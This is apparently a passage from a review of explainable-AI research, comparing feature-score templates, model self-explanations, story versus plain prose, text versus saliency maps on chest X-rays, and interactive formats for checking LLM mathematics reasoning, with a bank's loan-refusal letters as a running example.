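Many developers now have a language model turn feature scores into sentences, and others ask the model to explain itself. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared the two approaches using 1,204 pairs of questions. Three small open models answered questions about short passages. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages, with and without an explanation.

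To get the scores, they altered parts of the passage and measured how much the answer changed. Then they inserted the most influential part into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, a language model rewrote the result more fluently. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

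| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Influential text, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's own explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's own reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

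Most of the differences came from what the explanations contained rather than how well they read. A stilted template with a whole sentence of evidence did far better than a fluent rewrite. Using three influential sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points, but adding single words to a sentence lowered the gain. More detail helped only when it came in units that made sense on their own.

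Some of these gains may have little to do with explaining the model. A sentence from the passage can help GPT-5-mini answer the next question about that passage, and its answer will often match the model's. This would explain why Llama's chain of thought also improved predictions of the other two models' answers, by 18.2 points on average. When the researchers instead trained a small model to imitate the larger ones, only the chain of thought helped consistently. So the ranking in the table depends on the test as well as on the form of the explanation.

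Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, tested whether feature scores improve prose explanations. They had three language models write 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. Some models received feature scores from SHAP or LIME, two standard methods. Others received only the forecast, the input values and figures on the forecasting model's past accuracy. Two language models then rated each text from 1 to 5 for accuracy, helpfulness, and relevance to laypeople and to experts.

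Texts based on scores averaged 4.28, compared with 4.24 for texts written without them. Only relevance to experts improved significantly, from 3.78 to about 3.95. The choice of model to write the texts mattered much more, with averages of 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1, 4.29 for GPT-4o and 3.90 for Llama-3-8B. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two judges, which may have raised the ratings of its own texts.

Writers still need the scores as evidence of what the forecasting model used. The accuracy rating measured whether a text matched the information its writer had received, so a writer with no scores could not lose marks for contradicting them. Such a writer can produce a sensible account of a winter forecast just by knowing that winter raises electricity use in most homes. A bank that relied on such ratings might give its letter writer only the application and the refusal, and never notice that the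 reasons in its letters were guesses.

Giving a language model the scores does not guarantee an accurate narrative either. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) developed automatic measures for narratives that language models write from SHAP scores, and used them to identify new problems with hallucination, where a language model makes things up. But a narrative based on scores can be checked against them, so the bank could reject any letter that names a field with a negligible score or gets the direction of an effect wrong.

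Explanations of an easily interpreted model are not necessarily easy to read. One of the forecasting models, a traditional statistical one, has coefficients that an economist can interpret directly. Yet texts about this model had the lowest average rating among those written without feature scores (4.10, compared with 4.39 for the best). Lukassen and colleagues suggest that language models may have seen less text that explains such coefficients in plain language, but they did not test this. A bank that adopted Rudin's proposal to use a scorecard for lending would therefore still have to write a letter explaining its decision.

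### Stories and plain statements

Prose can present facts as a list of relationships or as a story with characters and events. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared the two forms in a study of 240 people, who studied diagrams of cause and effect in education and in monetary policy. Half read a direct description, and the other half read a story of nearly the same length with the same facts and numbers. Everyone then answered six questions that tested their reasoning about the causes.

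People who read the story got 91.5% of the answers right, compared with 87.9% for those who read the direct description. The main statistical test found no reliable difference, though a secondary analysis did. About three quarters of the participants answered every question correctly, which left little room for higher scores with either text.

The story helped most with questions about the total effect of a cause that works partly through another variable. In the education example, private tutoring affects test scores partly by changing how much pupils sleep, so holding sleep constant would remove part of tutoring's total effect. Readers of the story did about 9 points better on such questions in the secondary analysis, though there were only two of them. A sequence of events may make it easier to see that sleep comes between tutoring and the test. The story also made people feel more present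 in the situation, but it did not make them trust the account more.

In a second study, 24 people could switch freely between a diagram, a direct description and a story. All relied on the diagram or its numbers to work out the structure. Most used the direct description to check whether an effect was positive or negative, and the story to understand why unfamiliar things were connected. Seven found the characters and plot distracting, and 22 complained about length, repetition or technical terms. Asked about an ideal explanation, 21 wanted layers of detail that they could open when needed. Anik and Bunt's results suggest that such layers may please people without saving them much effort.

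These texts explained causes in the world. A writer who explained a bank's model through a story instead of a direct statement would have more opportunities to add a cause that the model never used, such as a car repair that makes a borrower on $2,800 miss a payment.

### Words and pictures

A sentence can name a finding and an image can show where it is, so doctors have good reason to want both. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of explanation with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialists. Each person examined 80 X-rays and decided whether a finding suggested by an AI system was present. For a quarter of the X-rays, they saw only the suggestion. For the others, they also saw a written explanation, a saliency map of the image, or both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

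The participants liked the written explanations best and the maps least. They thought the system with maps was less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier made all the suggestions. But when a suggestion was wrong, they were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a map alone. Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, because text also made people more willing to accept correct suggestions.

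Kayser and colleagues conclude that text and maps work best together, based on cases where the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion (a medically accurate explanation of a correct suggestion, or a poor explanation of a wrong one). In these cases, the combination raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. A map that highlights an irrelevant part of the lung can reveal an error that a reader could miss in a confidently worded sentence. But the combination seemed to do harm when a wrong suggestion came with a convincing explanation or a correct one came with a poor explanation. A hospital cannot tell in advance which kind of case it has, so the safest conclusion is that written explanations alone are risky.

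Illustrations were less useful in University of Amsterdam research on recommender systems. Wang (2026), in *Is explanation the cure?*, compared explanations of why a system recommended a particular film, explanations of how it worked in general, and explanations that covered both, each with or without illustrations. The combined explanations led to the best understanding, whether Wang tested people or asked them how well they understood. As plain text, they also modestly increased trust, but this gain disappeared when Wang added illustrations.

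Wang also tracked people's eye movements. People looked longest at the explanations that covered both. Those who looked longer tended to understand more, but not to trust the system more. The illustrations did not improve understanding. Unlike a map of an X-ray, they apparently gave people no evidence beyond what was in the text.

### Reasoning that people can step through

A screen can also let people move through an explanation at their own pace. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 125 university students who checked solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error. Each student saw all ten in a single format, either ordinary text or one of three interactive formats that presented the same steps as highlighted text,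 lines of simple computer code, or a diagram that linked each quantity to the next.

| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The differences in time between individual formats were not significant. The figures for judging solutions also call for caution, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment could hardly show whether the interactive formats also led students to call correct solutions wrong. The figures for finding the faulty step are more convincing, because suspicion alone would not lead students to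 the right step. The paper prints the same overall test statistic for all three outcomes, which is almost certainly a mistake, though its separate comparisons with ordinary text differ.

The interactive formats also added colours and a summary of the problem, so the experiment does not show how much the interaction contributed. It also tested only whether people could check the reasoning on the screen, not whether a model's answer depended on that reasoning. With a scorecard, the reasoning on the screen is the calculation that produces the answer. A bank that used one could show the applicant each field, the points it earned and the running total. The applicant could then step through the calculation, stop at an income of $2,800 and compare it with the payslip.

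### Results that carry over and results that may not

The form of explanation people like most may not be the one that helps them catch errors. This finding has the broadest support, having appeared both with X-rays and in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with photographs of meals. Zhou and colleagues' students are a partial exception, because they were most satisfied with the diagram and also found the most errors with it. This is probably because a student can see in the diagram itself whether a step is wrong, whereas a doctor who reads a confidently worded sentence about an X-ray has to check it against the image.

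Broader coverage improved understanding in the studies of music and film recommendations, and Wang found a similar benefit for news when comparing it with no explanation. But these were all recommender systems, where a bad suggestion does little harm. The apartment experiments also suggest a limit to the benefit, since people who saw the formula with all eight features were the worst at predicting the model's output. People probably benefit from learning what kinds of information a system uses and how the parts fit together, and much less from seeing every number.

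The value of pictures seems to depend on the task. The X-ray maps and the mathematics diagrams gave people something to check, while the film illustrations did not. The evidence that stories help is even narrower, coming from a single kind of question in one experiment. Hong and Roth's comparison of scores and self-explanations used language models as readers, so its results may not hold for people.

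How much an explanation helps also depends on who reads it. Wang found that the news recommender's explanations mainly helped people who already knew a lot about AI and felt positive about it, while others generally gained little. Lage and colleagues excluded 533 of their 900 recruits, nearly all for failing the practice questions, so their timings come from people who could already follow a list of rules. Zhou and colleagues tested university students on school mathematics. Loan applicants include many people like those these studies left out or did not help, so a bank that tested its letters only on its own staff would probably overestimate how much detail applicants can use.
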